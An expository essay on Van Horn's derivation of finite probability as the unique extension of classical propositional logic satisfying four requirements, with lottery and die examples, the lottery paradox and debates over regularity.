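# Extending classical propositional logic to plausible reasoning: proposed requirements and the systems that meet them

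## What it means to extend classical propositional logic

Classical propositional logic deals with whole statements and the words that combine them ("not", "and", "or", "if ... then"). It treats every statement as either true or false and determines which conclusions follow with certainty from a given premise. Most everyday and scientific reasoning needs more than this, because the available information usually doesn't settle the question of interest. A logic of plausible reasoning keeps the classical results when the premise proves or disproves a statement, and adds an account of how credible the statement is when the premise does neither.

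Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, illustrates plausible reasoning with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man crawl out of a jewelry store's broken window with a bag of jewelry. The policeman concludes that the man is dishonest. This does not follow deductively, since the man could be the store's owner, who was on his way home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and who went in to protect his stock. The evidence still strongly supports the policeman's conclusion. Jaynes regards the theory of such inferences as an extension of logic, not a weakened form of it, because it has content that deductive logic lacks.

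Modern work on plausible reasoning goes back to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. In 1946 Richard Cox published a paper on systems for reasoning about degrees of credibility, which Van Horn (2003) later revisited. Rudolf Carnap published *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1950, and George Pólya published two volumes on plausible reasoning in 1954. Jaynes drew on both Pólya and Cox in his 2003 book, published after his death. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) argued that the only possible extension of classical logic of this kind is probability theory for finitely many cases. Rival systems exist, and they differ largely in which properties of classical logic they preserve.

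### Statements, truth assignments and entailment

Classical propositional logic starts with propositional symbols, which are letters that stand for statements with no smaller logical parts. Let r stand for "it rains tomorrow" and w for "the street gets wet". A formula is a single symbol or an expression that combines symbols using "not" and "and". The other connectives are abbreviations. For example, "if r then w" is short for "not both r and not-w", so it is false only if it rains and the street stays dry, and it is true whenever it does not rain.

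A truth assignment makes each propositional symbol either true or false, so n symbols have 2ⁿ possible assignments. Each assignment determines whether every formula built from those symbols is true or false. For example, "if r then w" is true under three of the four assignments to r and w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives the formula "not A, or not both B and C", which is true under seven of the eight assignments and false only when A, B and C are all true.

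A formula is satisfiable if at least one truth assignment makes it true. "r and not w" is satisfiable, even though a dry street in the rain would be odd, while "r and not r" is not. Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same assignments make them true, as with "not both r and w" and "not r, or not w". Formulas that are not equivalent on their own can be equivalent given a premise, as r and w are given "r if and only if w".

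Entailment is the central notion. A premise X entails a statement A when every truth assignment that makes X true also makes A true. For example, the premise "r, and if r then w" is true only when r and w are both true, so it entails w. Listing the truth assignments is enough to check any such claim. "And" joins several premises into one.

This check does not depend on what the symbols mean. *Review of Propositional Logic, Part 3* gives an example that treats "x < 3" and "x < 5" as two propositional symbols. The first does not entail the second unless we add premises about the order of the numbers. Any relevant background knowledge therefore has to go into the premise. The same holds for an extended logic in which a statement's credibility depends only on the statement and the premise, as Van Horn requires.

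### What entailment leaves open

Suppose a lottery has three tickets and exactly one of them wins. Let s1, s2 and s3 stand for "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and "ticket 3 wins", and let the premise X be that exactly one of the three is true. X is all that anyone knows about the draw. Three of the eight truth assignments make X true, one for each possible winner.

A query is a statement whose credibility is in question. It is certainly true if X entails it, certainly false if X entails its negation, and undecided otherwise. For example, "s1 or s2 or s3" is certainly true, "s1 and s2" is certainly false, and both s1 and "s1 or s2" are undecided. Given X, a query is determined by which of the three outcomes make it true, so there are eight queries that are not equivalent. One is certainly true, one is certainly false and six are undecided. With ten tickets, entailment settles only 2 of the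 1,024 queries.

An extension has to do better with the queries that classical logic leaves undecided. Van Horn uses a plausibility function, which assigns a value, written A | X, to each query A and satisfiable premise X. If X entails A, the value must be the one for "certainly true", and if X entails not-A, it must be the one for "certainly false". In all other cases, the value is somewhere in between. The values need not be numbers, and Van Horn does not initially require every pair of them to be comparable.

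Probability fits this description, with 1 and 0 as the two extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that it extends classical logic in the sense that an ordinary truth assignment is a probability function that takes only the values 0 and 1. Probability also presupposes classical logic, since its axioms refer to statements that are true under every assignment and to pairs of statements that cannot be true together. But agreeing with classical logic at the extremes does not determine the values in between. A system could give all six undecided queries the single value "unknown" and still agree with classical logic on every query that classical logic decides. Excluding such a system requires further demands on the values in between, and the most natural source for them is the behavior of entailment.

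### Properties of classical logic that one might keep

Three of these properties concern things that entailment does not depend on: wording, definitions and irrelevant premises. Logically equivalent premises have the same consequences, and a query can be replaced by any other that is equivalent to it given the premise. In the lottery, "ticket 3 wins" and "tickets 1 and 2 both lose" are interchangeable. If we define a new symbol d by adding "d if and only if s1 or s2" to the premise, we get new conclusions about d, but no new conclusions that leave d out. Adding "it rains in Lima" to X yields nothing new about the tickets, provided the addition is satisfiable (an unsatisfiable premise entails everything). Logicians call both additions conservative extensions, because nothing new follows from them in the old vocabulary.

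Classical entailment is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never cancels a conclusion. A further premise can only rule out truth assignments, and whatever is true under all the original assignments is still true under those that remain. Classical conclusions are also closed under conjunction, so if X entails A and X entails B, then X entails "A and B". Mathematicians rely on this in long proofs when they combine earlier results without wondering whether the combination is less secure than its parts.

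Truth-functionality is a property of truth assignments, not of entailment. Under any one assignment, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. The English word "necessarily" does not work like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives two true statements, "2 + 2 = 4" and "someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia". If "necessarily" is added to the front of each, only the first remains true.

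The remaining property is an ordering. Given X, a statement A ranks below B when X entails "if A then B" but not the converse. In the lottery, s1 ranks below "s1 or s2", which ranks below "s1 or s2 or s3", and a contradiction ranks below all of them. Van Horn calls this the implication ordering and reads it as an ordering of plausibility that classical logic already contains. On this reading, B is strictly more plausible than A because B is true in every outcome X allows where A is true, and in at least one where A is false. The single value "unknown" is then too coarse, since it puts s1 level with "s1 or s2". Adding more tickets makes the chain longer, and Van Horn uses a similar chain to show that no finite set of values is enough for every premise.

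The ordering is only partial, though, and ranks six of the fifteen pairs formed by the six undecided queries. It does not rank s1 against s2, or s3 against "s1 or s2", although most people would rather hold two tickets than one. Further information can also make ranked queries equivalent, as happens to s1 and "s1 or s2" when we learn that ticket 2 has lost. Much of the disagreement between the rival systems is about the pairs that the ordering leaves unranked. Van Horn's four requirements are the three forms of indifference and the preservation of this ordering.

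### Why they cannot all survive

The lottery example shows that we cannot keep all of these properties if we want to draw conclusions that are merely probable, even though each property looks harmless.

If the three tickets have equal chances, each loses with probability two thirds. A rule of accepting any statement that is more likely than not therefore lets us conclude, of each ticket, that it loses. By closure under conjunction, we can then conclude that all three lose, but X entails that one of them wins. A stricter rule does not help, because a larger lottery leads to the same contradiction. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who published the puzzle in 1961, used a thousand tickets, each of which loses with probability 0.999.

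Three principles together produce the contradiction: high probability suffices for belief, beliefs are closed under conjunction, and it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction. According to Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, very few philosophers have proposed dropping the ban on contradictions. The earliest response was to drop closure under conjunction. Most philosophers later judged that this gave up too much and tried to replace the probability threshold instead, but there is still nothing close to a consensus.

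The problem is easy to miss in short arguments because a few small uncertainties add up to little. The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes, and Ernest Adams made it the basis of his probability logic. If two premises each have an uncertainty of 0.001, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.998. With a thousand such premises, the sum is 1, so the conclusion can have a probability of 0. This happens in Kyburg's lottery, where "every ticket loses" has an uncertainty of 1. It also happens in the three-ticket lottery, where three premises each have an uncertainty of one third.

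Monotonicity also causes difficulty in the same setting. Someone who has concluded that ticket 1 loses and then hears that tickets 2 and 3 have lost must take the conclusion back, since the enlarged premise entails s1. Reasoning in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion is non-monotonic. Classical entailment never allows this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that most logics for revisable conclusions violate monotonicity for this reason. A graded system that agrees with entailment on the certain cases keeps part of the property. Anything certain given X stays certain when information is added, as long as the premises remain satisfiable, and only the values in between can both rise and fall.

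Truth-functionality fares worst, even without a rule of acceptance. Exchanging s1 and s2 leaves X unchanged, so the two should have the same value. Van Horn derives this from indifference to wording and to definitions. If the value of an "or" statement depended only on the values of its parts, "s1 or s1" and "s1 or s2" would also have the same value. But "s1 or s1" is equivalent to s1, which ranks strictly below "s1 or s2" in the implication ordering. A system therefore cannot be truth-functional if it preserves this ordering and gives equal values to equivalent statements and to interchangeable tickets.

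### Degree of truth and degree of credibility

Truth-functional systems with many values are useful to logicians, but those values represent degrees of truth rather than degrees of plausibility. If a woman is known to be 175 centimeters tall, there may be no sharp answer to whether she counts as tall, and no further measurement would supply one, so "she is tall" could reasonably be true to a degree. "It will rain tomorrow" will turn out true or false, and only its credibility today comes in degrees. Jaynes illustrates the distinction with two claims about music. The claim that Beethoven and Berlioz never met is definite, even if nobody can now establish it, but the claim that Beethoven's music has "a better sustained quality" than Berlioz's is not, and Jaynes excludes it from his theory, at least to begin with.

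Credibility can also concern past events. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, cite the mathematician Émile Borel's remark that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a coin after the toss and before anyone looks. At that point, the statement "it landed heads" already has its truth value.

Hans Reichenbach and others have nevertheless interpreted probabilities as generalized truth values. Alfred Tarski and Adams objected that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probabilities of A and of B. Suppose a coin has probability one half of landing heads and one half of landing tails. Hosni and Landes observe that a truth-functional rule would have to give "heads and heads" the same value as "heads and not heads", although the first has probability one half and the second has probability zero. Many-valued logics often give "A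 and B" the lesser of the two values. For a borderline case of tallness, this makes "she is tall and she is not tall" half true, which is at least arguable. For the coin, it would make "heads and not heads" half credible, although entailment already makes that statement certainly false.

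## Four requirements taken from classical logic

An extension cannot keep every property of classical logic, so Van Horn keeps four and leaves out those that caused the contradictions in the lottery. He does not require values to be truth-functional, merely plausible statements to be closed under conjunction, or their values to stay the same when new information arrives. He proves that only the counting rule satisfies all four properties. Under this rule, the value of a query is the fraction of the truth assignments satisfying the premise that also satisfy the query.

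The argument for Van Horn's requirements is that each one copies a property of entailment. Earlier axioms for plausible reasoning described how degrees of credibility should combine, and critics could reasonably ask why they should combine in that way. A critic who rejects one of the three indifference requirements has to hold that a rewording, a definition or an unrelated premise can change how credible a statement is, although it never changes whether the statement follows. A critic who rejects the ordering requirement has to hold that B can be no more credible than A, although B is true in every open case where A is true and in some others. Van Horn thinks this leaves far less room for objections than the earlier axioms did.

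### One function for every problem

The requirements apply to the plausibility function A | X. Before stating them, Van Horn assumes that the function's value depends only on the query A and the premise X. He also assumes that the same function applies to every subject, and that the propositional symbols for every subject come from one infinite set. Everything we know about a subject, including the intended meanings of the symbols, must appear in the premise as a formula.

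He compares the function to a computer program whose only information is two strings of text, a query and a premise. If a casino and a hospital submit the same two strings, they get the same answer.

Likewise, whether X entails A depends only on X and A. Chemists and lawyers use the same entailment relation with different premises. The function needs only one premise because, by the compactness theorem, anything that follows from an infinite set of premises also follows from finitely many of them, which can be joined into one with "and".

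A die roll illustrates what the assumptions require. Let s1 to s6 stand for the six possible results. The function does not depend on what the letters mean, so the premise X has to state that exactly one of them is true. X is the conjunction of "s1 or s2 or s3 or s4 or s5 or s6" and fifteen formulas of the form "not both s1 and s2", one for each pair. Six of the 64 truth assignments satisfy it. The plausibility of rolling a 2 is s2 | X. If we learn that the result is odd, we add "s1 or s3 or s5" to the premise and do not change the function.

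Other writers assume either a separate function for each problem or a single function with information about the subject as a hidden extra input. Van Horn blames much of the controversy over Cox's theorem on these differing assumptions. He also rejects a separate list of permitted symbols for each problem, because the list would be another hidden input.

Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, adopt much the same rule about premises. In their system, anything empirical must go into the propositions. A probability expresses only a relation between propositions, and reason alone can determine that relation. Two observers with different experience may disagree about whether B is true, but they will agree about the probability of A given B.

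Some of what we know may not be expressible as a formula. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that two symptoms tend to occur together without being able to name a proposition that connects them. Van Horn raises this possibility, calling such relationships "soft", but does not try to settle it. He claims only that the four requirements determine the function if all the available background information is in propositional form and included in the premise.

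### Wording, definitions and irrelevant premises

R1, the equivalence requirement, concerns wording. *If X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are logically equivalent given X, then A | X = B | Y.*

Entailment has this property because it depends only on truth values under the assignments that satisfy the premise. Equivalent premises are true under the same assignments, so they entail the same statements. If A and B are equivalent given X, they have the same truth value under every assignment that satisfies X, so X entails both of them or neither. For example, "s1 or s3 or s5" and "not s2, not s4 and not s6" are two ways to state that the die shows an odd number. Without the die premise they are not equivalent, since the first is true under 56 of the 64 assignments and the second under only 8. They agree under all six assignments that satisfy the die premise, so R1 requires them to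 have the same value given that premise.

Among people who accept classical logic, R1 is the least controversial of the four. *The Principles of Probability* (2025), which develops its own inductive logic, proves a counterpart of R1 as a proposition. Van Horn does not try to cover intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law.

R2 is the definition requirement. *If s is a symbol that does not occur in A, X or E, then A | X = A | (s if and only if E) and X.*

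Mathematicians often introduce a new symbol as shorthand for a long expression, and they don't expect this to affect theorems that don't use it. In propositional logic, defining s as shorthand for E neither adds nor removes cases. Every truth assignment that satisfies X determines whether E is true, so it extends in exactly one way to an assignment that also satisfies the definition. A query without s is therefore true under all the extended assignments if and only if it was true under all the original ones. In the die example, if we define e as "s2 or s4 or s6", R2 requires s6 to keep the value it had.

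The defined symbol has to be new, because defining a symbol already in the premise can add information. For example, "s1 if and only if s2" has the form of a definition, but s1 already occurs in the die premise. Exactly one of the six symbols is true, so s1 and s2 can agree only if both are false. Adding the formula to the premise therefore rules out two of the six results.

R3 is the irrelevance requirement. *If Y is a satisfiable formula that shares no symbol with A or X, then A | X = A | Y and X.*

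Let Y be the earlier statement "if r then w" about rain and a wet street. Three truth assignments to r and w satisfy Y, and each can occur with each of the six results of the die, so 18 assignments satisfy X and Y together. All six results still occur among them, so adding Y makes no uncertain statement about the die certain. R3 requires that a 6 also stay exactly as plausible as before. R3 doesn't cover "if it rains tomorrow, the die shows a 6", because that formula shares the symbol s6 with the premise.

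Under R3, atomic statements start out unconnected. Rain makes a wet street more plausible only if the premise contains a formula that links them. Carnap's preferred system conflicts with R3 because it has some connections built in.

A critic could try to avoid R2 and R3 by fixing a short list of symbols for each problem, leaving no room for new definitions or unrelated information. Van Horn answers that in classical logic we can always extend a vocabulary or merge two unrelated problems, and that a ban on doing so would be "artificial and unreasonable". *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (Surace, 2026) similarly treats every finite system of statements as part of a larger one, and requires that an acceptable assignment of values to the larger system remain acceptable when restricted to the smaller one.

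### The ordering requirement

R4 preserves the implication ordering. *There is a partial order on plausibility values such that, for every satisfiable X, if X entails "if A then B" but not "if B then A", then A | X is strictly less than B | X.*

With the die, "the result is 2" ranks below "the result is even", which ranks below "the result is not 1". Fiorillo and colleagues reach the same strict ordering for "and". They argue that there must be less evidence for "A and B" than for A unless A guarantees B, and that we can see this without knowing what A and B are about.

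The other three requirements only make values equal, so they would allow a function that gives every query the same value. They would also allow the function with three values, "certainly false", "unknown" and "certainly true", which was too coarse for the lottery. Van Horn needs R4 to make some values differ. His proof uses it only for premises like the one in the lottery, where exactly one of several symbols is true, and for queries like s1 and "s1 or s2". He states it more generally because that makes the reason for it easier to see.

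### Renaming and negation

R2 looks like mere permission to abbreviate, but it has much larger consequences when we combine it with R1. The simplest is that the names of the symbols don't matter. Suppose that t occurs in neither A nor X, and let A* and X* be A and X with t in place of s throughout. Van Horn's derivation has four steps:

1. A | X = A | (t if and only if s) and X. This is R2, since t is new.
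2. A | (t if and only if s) and X = A* | (t if and only if s) and X*. This is R1, because the definition gives s and t the same truth value, and we can write one for the other.
3. A* | (t if and only if s) and X* = A* | (s if and only if t) and X*. This is R1 again, since "if and only if" works in both directions.
4. A* | (s if and only if t) and X* = A* | X*. This is R2 in reverse. The symbol s now occurs only in its own definition, so we can drop the definition.

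We can also swap two symbols by renaming both to new symbols, then giving each the other's old name. In the lottery, swapping s1 and s2 turns the premise "exactly one of s1, s2, s3" into an equivalent premise, so tickets 1 and 2 must be equally plausible winners. The same argument works for any two symbols whose swap produces an equivalent premise.

This resembles the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Van Horn's result is more general, because the two statements don't have to exclude each other. If we know only that at least one of a and b is true, a and b are equally plausible, although both may be true. Jaynes had directly required a reasoner to assign the same plausibilities in two problems if its knowledge of them differs only in the labels. Clayton and Waddington, whose work inspired Van Horn's,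 assumed indifference to renaming, while Van Horn derives it from R1 and R2.

One of Surace's five principles likewise makes the rules independent of how we label statements. The five principles lead to values that add over mutually exclusive statements, but these values can be negative or even complex. To get ordinary probabilities, Surace needs a further condition about what happens when we restrict attention to some of the possibilities. So independence from labels leads to probability only if something else in the system plays the role that R4 plays in Van Horn's.

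A similar derivation shows that replacing a symbol s with "not s" throughout the query and premise leaves the value unchanged. We define t as "not s", write "not t" for s throughout, restate the definition as one of s as "not t", drop it, and rename t as s. If the replacement turns the premise into an equivalent one, then s and "not s" are equally plausible. This happens whenever the premise contains no information about s.

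This does not happen with the die, because swapping s6 for "not s6" changes the premise "exactly one of s1 to s6 is true". A 6 therefore doesn't have to be as plausible as the other five results together. Fiorillo and colleagues discuss the statement that the sun will rise tomorrow. If we distinguish only between this statement and its negation, its probability is one half. They accept the mathematics but object to treating the statement and its negation as single indivisible possibilities when we know much more about sunrises. In Van Horn's system, that knowledge has to go into the premise.

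### Changing the vocabulary

Two vocabularies can describe the same situation even when neither is just a relabeling of the other. Suppose a quantity x can have any of several values in increasing order. We could use symbols for statements like "x equals v" and express "x is at most v" by joining several of them with "or". We could also use symbols for "x is at most v" and express "x equals v" as "x is at most v, and x is not at most the next lower value". Both vocabularies can express the same things, so it seems that the choice between them should not affect plausibility.

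In the three-ticket lottery, let x be the number of the winning ticket. Then s1, s2 and s3 mean that x equals 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Let t1, t2 and t3 mean that x is at most 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

| Winning ticket | s1 | s2 | s3 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | false | true |

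When one set of symbols replaces the other, the premise must also express what the new symbols mean. Otherwise t1 could be true while t2 is false, which would make the winning number at most 1 but not at most 2. The premise must therefore contain "if t1 then t2" and "if t2 then t3". Van Horn mentions only formulas of this kind, but the premise must also contain t3. Otherwise all three symbols could be false, a case that matches none of the possible winning tickets.

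His general definition handles such complications by comparing truth assignments. A change of variables from A and X to A′ and X′ is a one-to-one pairing of the assignments that satisfy X with those that satisfy X′, such that A is true under an assignment exactly when A′ is true under its partner. In the table, each row gives one pair, and the query "s1 or s2" corresponds to t2. Such a change does not affect entailment. If A is true under every assignment that satisfies X, then A′ is true under every partner, and the partners are all the assignments that satisfy X′.

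If R1 and R2 hold, plausibility cannot depend on it either. For the lottery, we start with the s-premise and add definitions of t1 as s1, t2 as "s1 or s2", and t3 as "s1 or s2 or s3". By R2, this changes no value of a query about the s-symbols. Exactly three assignments to the six symbols now satisfy the premise, and these are the rows of the table. The same three assignments satisfy the t-premise with definitions of s1 as t1, s2 as "t2 and not t1", and s3 as "t3 and not t2". The two extended premises are thus equivalent, so R1 lets us exchange them and write t2 for "s1 or s2". By R2, we can then remove the definitions of the s-symbols. The value of "s1 or s2" given the s-premise therefore equals the value of t2 given the t-premise.

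The reverse also holds, since adding a definition is a change of variables. Given R1, Van Horn could have required invariance under changes of variables instead of R2, but he chose R2 because it is easier to explain and justify. A critic who thinks the choice of vocabulary should matter therefore has to reject R2, even if adding definitions seems harmless.

### What Van Horn does not assume

Renaming lets us compare the lottery queries that the implication ordering left unranked. For example, s3 has the same value as s1, and by R4 s1 has a lower value than "s1 or s2", so s3 does too. By the same reasoning, all queries that name one ticket have the same value, all queries that name two tickets have the same value, and any query that names one ticket is less plausible than any that names two. The eight queries therefore have four values, which we can order without using numbers.

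Van Horn does not require numbers or a complete ranking, and also does not assume any rule that derives the plausibility of "not A" from that of A, or the plausibility of "A and B" from simpler plausibilities. Cox's theorem starts from rules of both kinds, and much of the criticism of the theorem is about these rules. Van Horn instead derives the familiar rules of probability as theorems.

This simplicity depends on the assumptions about the function. The argument that tickets 1 and 2 are equally plausible works only because the premise is the function's only source of information. Van Horn's system does not use a gambler's tip about ticket 1 unless the gambler expresses it as a formula.

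### Whether an open possibility can have zero plausibility

R4 has drawn the most direct objection, specifically to the word "strictly". Van Horn presented the theorem to a wider audience in a 2017 forum post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*. One commenter asked why R4 has "less than" where "less than or equal to" might do, then worked out that the strict version requires every logically possible world to have a nonzero probability, which the commenter called "a pretty strong assumption".

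Let A be a contradiction and B any statement that X leaves open. X entails "if A then B", because A is never true. X does not entail "if B then A", because that would rule B out. R4 therefore gives B a strictly higher value than A, however far-fetched B is. For example, if a premise allows a coin to land on its edge, that result must have a value above zero, even for someone who would prefer to ignore it.

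Van Horn replied in the discussion that plausibilities are properties of the information we have, all of which X contains, and not of the external world. If X does not rule out a possible world, nothing justifies giving that world probability zero, because zero would express complete confidence that the world is impossible. On this view, the critic is the one who risks over-confidence. Anyone who knows that the coin cannot land on its edge should add this to the premise, and the probability of that outcome is then zero.

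Philosophers use the name "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility have a positive probability, and there are other arguments for it. One is that if we update probabilities in the standard way, by conditioning on the evidence, a statement with probability zero stays at zero whatever we learn afterwards. Another, which goes back to Abner Shimony in 1955, is about betting. If I give ticket 1 no chance of winning, I should see nothing wrong with a bet in which I lose a dollar if ticket 1 wins and receive nothing if it loses, even though I could lose money and could never gain any. Fiorillo and colleagues also require more evidence for a possibility than for an impossibility, and they criticize standard probability theory for giving both a probability of zero when there are infinitely many possibilities.

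There are serious arguments against regularity. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hajek considers regularity for both logical and metaphysical possibility, and argues that combining regularity with the probability calculus is untenable. Debates about regularity often concern infinite sets of outcomes. If infinitely many outcomes are equally probable, the probability of each cannot be a positive real number, because the probabilities of finitely many of them would already add up to more than one. This problem does not affect R4 as Van Horn states it, since any query and premise contain only finitely many symbols.

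Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could comply with regularity, a different objection that also applies to finite cases. A long formula may be contradictory without anyone noticing, and someone who cannot tell whether it is contradictory cannot tell whether to assign it probability zero.

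## From the four requirements to counting cases

For any query A and premise X, let n be the number of truth assignments that satisfy X, and let m be the number of those that also make A true. Under the counting rule, the value of A given X is m/n. To derive this rule, Van Horn first uses R1 and R2 to show that the value depends only on m and n. He then uses R3 to show that it depends only on their ratio, and finally R4 to show that a larger ratio always gives a higher value.

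### Turning any problem into a lottery

The first stage, Lemma 6 in the paper, contains most of the argument. By this lemma, R1 and R2 together imply that A | X equals the value of "t1 or t2 or ... or tm" given that exactly one of t1 to tn is true, where the t's are any symbols that do not occur in A or X. Every query therefore has the same value as the claim that one of m tickets wins a lottery with n tickets.

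Take the query a and the premise "a or b". The premise rules out only the assignment that makes both symbols false, so n is 3. We number the other three assignments so that those that make a true come first. In the first, a and b are both true. In the second, only a is true, and in the third, only b is true. Two of the three make a true, so m is 2. Four steps lead from this problem to the three-ticket lottery:

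1. We add three definitions to the premise: t1 as "a and b", t2 as "a and not b", and t3 as "b and not a". Each t is new, so by R2 the value of a does not change.
2. Given the enlarged premise, a is true exactly when t1 or t2 is true. By R1, we can replace the query a with "t1 or t2".
3. The enlarged premise is equivalent to a different formula, which joins "exactly one of t1, t2, t3" to a definition of a as "t1 or t2" and a definition of b as "t1 or t3". By R1, we can replace the first formula with the second.
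4. The symbols a and b now occur only in their own definitions, so by R2 we can remove both definitions.

The result is "t1 or t2" given that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true. The third step is the least obvious, but we can check it by listing cases. There are 32 assignments to the five symbols. Only three satisfy the first formula, and the same three satisfy the second:

| a | b | t1 | t2 | t3 |
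|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | false | true |

The same steps work for any query and premise. We define each t to describe one satisfying assignment in full, by joining all the old symbols with "and" and negating those the assignment makes false. In the third step, each old symbol becomes the "or" of the t's whose assignments make it true. If no satisfying assignment makes the symbol true, we define it as a contradiction such as "t1 and not t1". The lottery can have many tickets, for example 1,024 when the premise places no constraint on ten symbols.

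By the lemma, renaming a symbol, replacing it with its negation or changing the vocabulary leaves plausibility unchanged, because none of these operations changes m or n.

We may also include symbols that occur in neither the query nor the premise. Each one doubles both m and n, because every assignment splits into two, one with the extra symbol true and one with it false. If we add a symbol c to the example above, m is 4 and n is 6. The query "the die shows at most 4" has the same counts, given the die premise. R1 and R2 are therefore enough to make a, given "a or b", as plausible as rolling at most 4.

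### Why only the ratio matters

Doubling does not connect all pairs of counts with the same ratio. Let h stand for "the coin lands heads", and let the premise be the uninformative "h or not h". Then m is 1 and n is 2. For "the die shows an even number", m is 3 and n is 6. Both ratios are one half, but repeated doubling never turns 1 and 2 into 3 and 6.

R3 closes this gap. We add an unrelated three-ticket lottery, with new symbols u1, u2 and u3, to the premise about the coin. The lottery shares no symbol with h, so by R3 the value of h stays the same. Each of the coin's two results can occur with each of the three winning tickets, so six assignments satisfy the premise, and h is true in three of them. By Lemma 6, heads is as plausible as an even number on the die.

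The general statement is Lemma 10. Adding an unrelated lottery with k tickets to a lottery with n tickets multiplies both counts by k, and R3 keeps the value the same. The counts m and n therefore give the same value as km and kn, for every k. If two pairs of counts have the same ratio, such as 2 out of 3 and 10 out of 15, we can multiply each pair by the other's total. Here both pairs become 30 out of 45, so their values are equal.

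Van Horn uses R3 here only when the irrelevant premise describes a lottery. This stage therefore assumes only that, for example, a separate raffle in another town has no bearing on the coin.

### Putting the ratios in order

The requirements so far allow all the values to be equal. R4 rules this out, but it directly compares only queries that have the same premise. For example, the implication ordering does not compare the query a given "a or b" with the query "h1 or h2" given no information, where h1 and h2 stand for heads on two throws of a coin. The first query has the ratio 2/3. The second has the ratio 3/4, because three of the four assignments to h1 and h2 make it true.

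The first two stages let us move both queries into one lottery with twelve tickets. Since 2/3 is 8/12 and 3/4 is 9/12, the first query has the same value as "one of tickets 1 to 8 wins", and the second has the same value as "one of tickets 1 to 9 wins". Both queries now have the same premise, and the first statement implies the second but not vice versa, so the first query is less plausible by R4.

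Any two fractions have a common denominator, so the argument works for any two ratios, and a smaller ratio always has a strictly lower value. The converse also holds, because a ratio that is not smaller is equal or larger, so its value is equal or higher. This equivalence is Lemma 13.

Theorem 14 combines the three stages. If a plausibility function satisfies R1 to R4, its values match one to one, and in the same order, with the fractions from 0 to 1, and the value of A given X matches m/n. Every fraction m/n occurs, since it is the ratio for winning a lottery of n tickets when holding m of them.

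R4 assumes only a partial order, but the theorem implies that any two values are comparable, since any two fractions are. Many critics of probability object to the assumption that a person can always say which of two unrelated statements is more credible. Van Horn derives comparability rather than assuming it, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the four requirements or the assumptions about the function.

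The theorem leaves open what the values are. They could be odds, so that winning with two of three tickets has the value "2 to 1", or words in a language with infinitely many of them. The requirements fix which queries are equally plausible and which are more plausible than others, and any labels that respect this order will do. The label m/n is natural because it is the only one that gives certain truth the value 1 and makes the values of mutually exclusive statements add up. In a lottery with n tickets, the n statements of the form "ticket i wins" are equally plausible and their values add up to 1, so each has the value 1/n, and winning with m tickets has the value m/n.

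### The sum and product rules

On this scale, the usual laws of probability follow from counting cases. If A is true in m of the n cases, "not A" is true in the other n − m, so the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. If A and B are never true together, the number of cases where "A or B" is true is the number for A plus the number for B, so the probabilities add.

By the product rule, the probability of "A and B" given X equals the probability of B given X times the probability of A given "B and X". If n cases satisfy X, B is true in p of them, and A is also true in m of those p, the rule becomes m/n = (p/n) × (m/p).

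On the die, let B be "the result is even" and A be "the result is at most 4". Three of the six results are even, and two of these three are at most 4, so the probability of both is 1/2 times 2/3, or 1/3. In the other order, four of the six results are at most 4, and two of these four are even, which gives 2/3 times 1/2. Since the two products must be equal, we can calculate the probability of B given A from the probability of A given B. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence.

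If B contradicts X, then "B and X" is unsatisfiable, and the plausibility function is undefined when that is the premise. Van Horn extends the function by giving every query probability 1 when the premise is unsatisfiable, because such a premise entails everything. The product rule still holds, since both sides are zero.

### A function that meets all four

Theorem 14 describes any function that satisfies the four requirements, but it does not establish that such a function exists. If the requirements contradicted each other, the theorem would be true only because no function satisfied them. In Theorem 16, Van Horn shows that such a function does exist by checking that the counting rule, with m/n as the value of A given X, satisfies each requirement.

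He first shows that the rule is well defined. Counting cases over more symbols than those in A and X does not change the result, because each extra symbol doubles both counts.

The rewordings and definitions that R1 and R2 cover change neither count, for the same reasons that they leave entailment unchanged. The irrelevant premise in R3 multiplies both counts by the number of ways to satisfy that premise. For example, adding "if r then w" to the die premise changes the counts for a 6 from 1 and 6 to 3 and 18.

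For R4, if A ranks strictly below B in the implication ordering, then B is true in at least one more case than A, while n is the same for both.

The counting rule also agrees with entailment at the extremes. X entails A exactly when m equals n, and X entails "not A" exactly when m is 0.

### Dropping one requirement at a time

None of the four requirements follows from the other three, since for each one there is a function that violates it and satisfies the rest. A critic can therefore reject any one of them without having to reject another. Van Horn's paper contains only the function that violates R4, but the other three functions are easy to check by hand.

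The function that was too coarse for the lottery breaks R4. Its only values are "certainly false", "unknown" and "certainly true", and it satisfies R1 to R3 because it copies entailment exactly.

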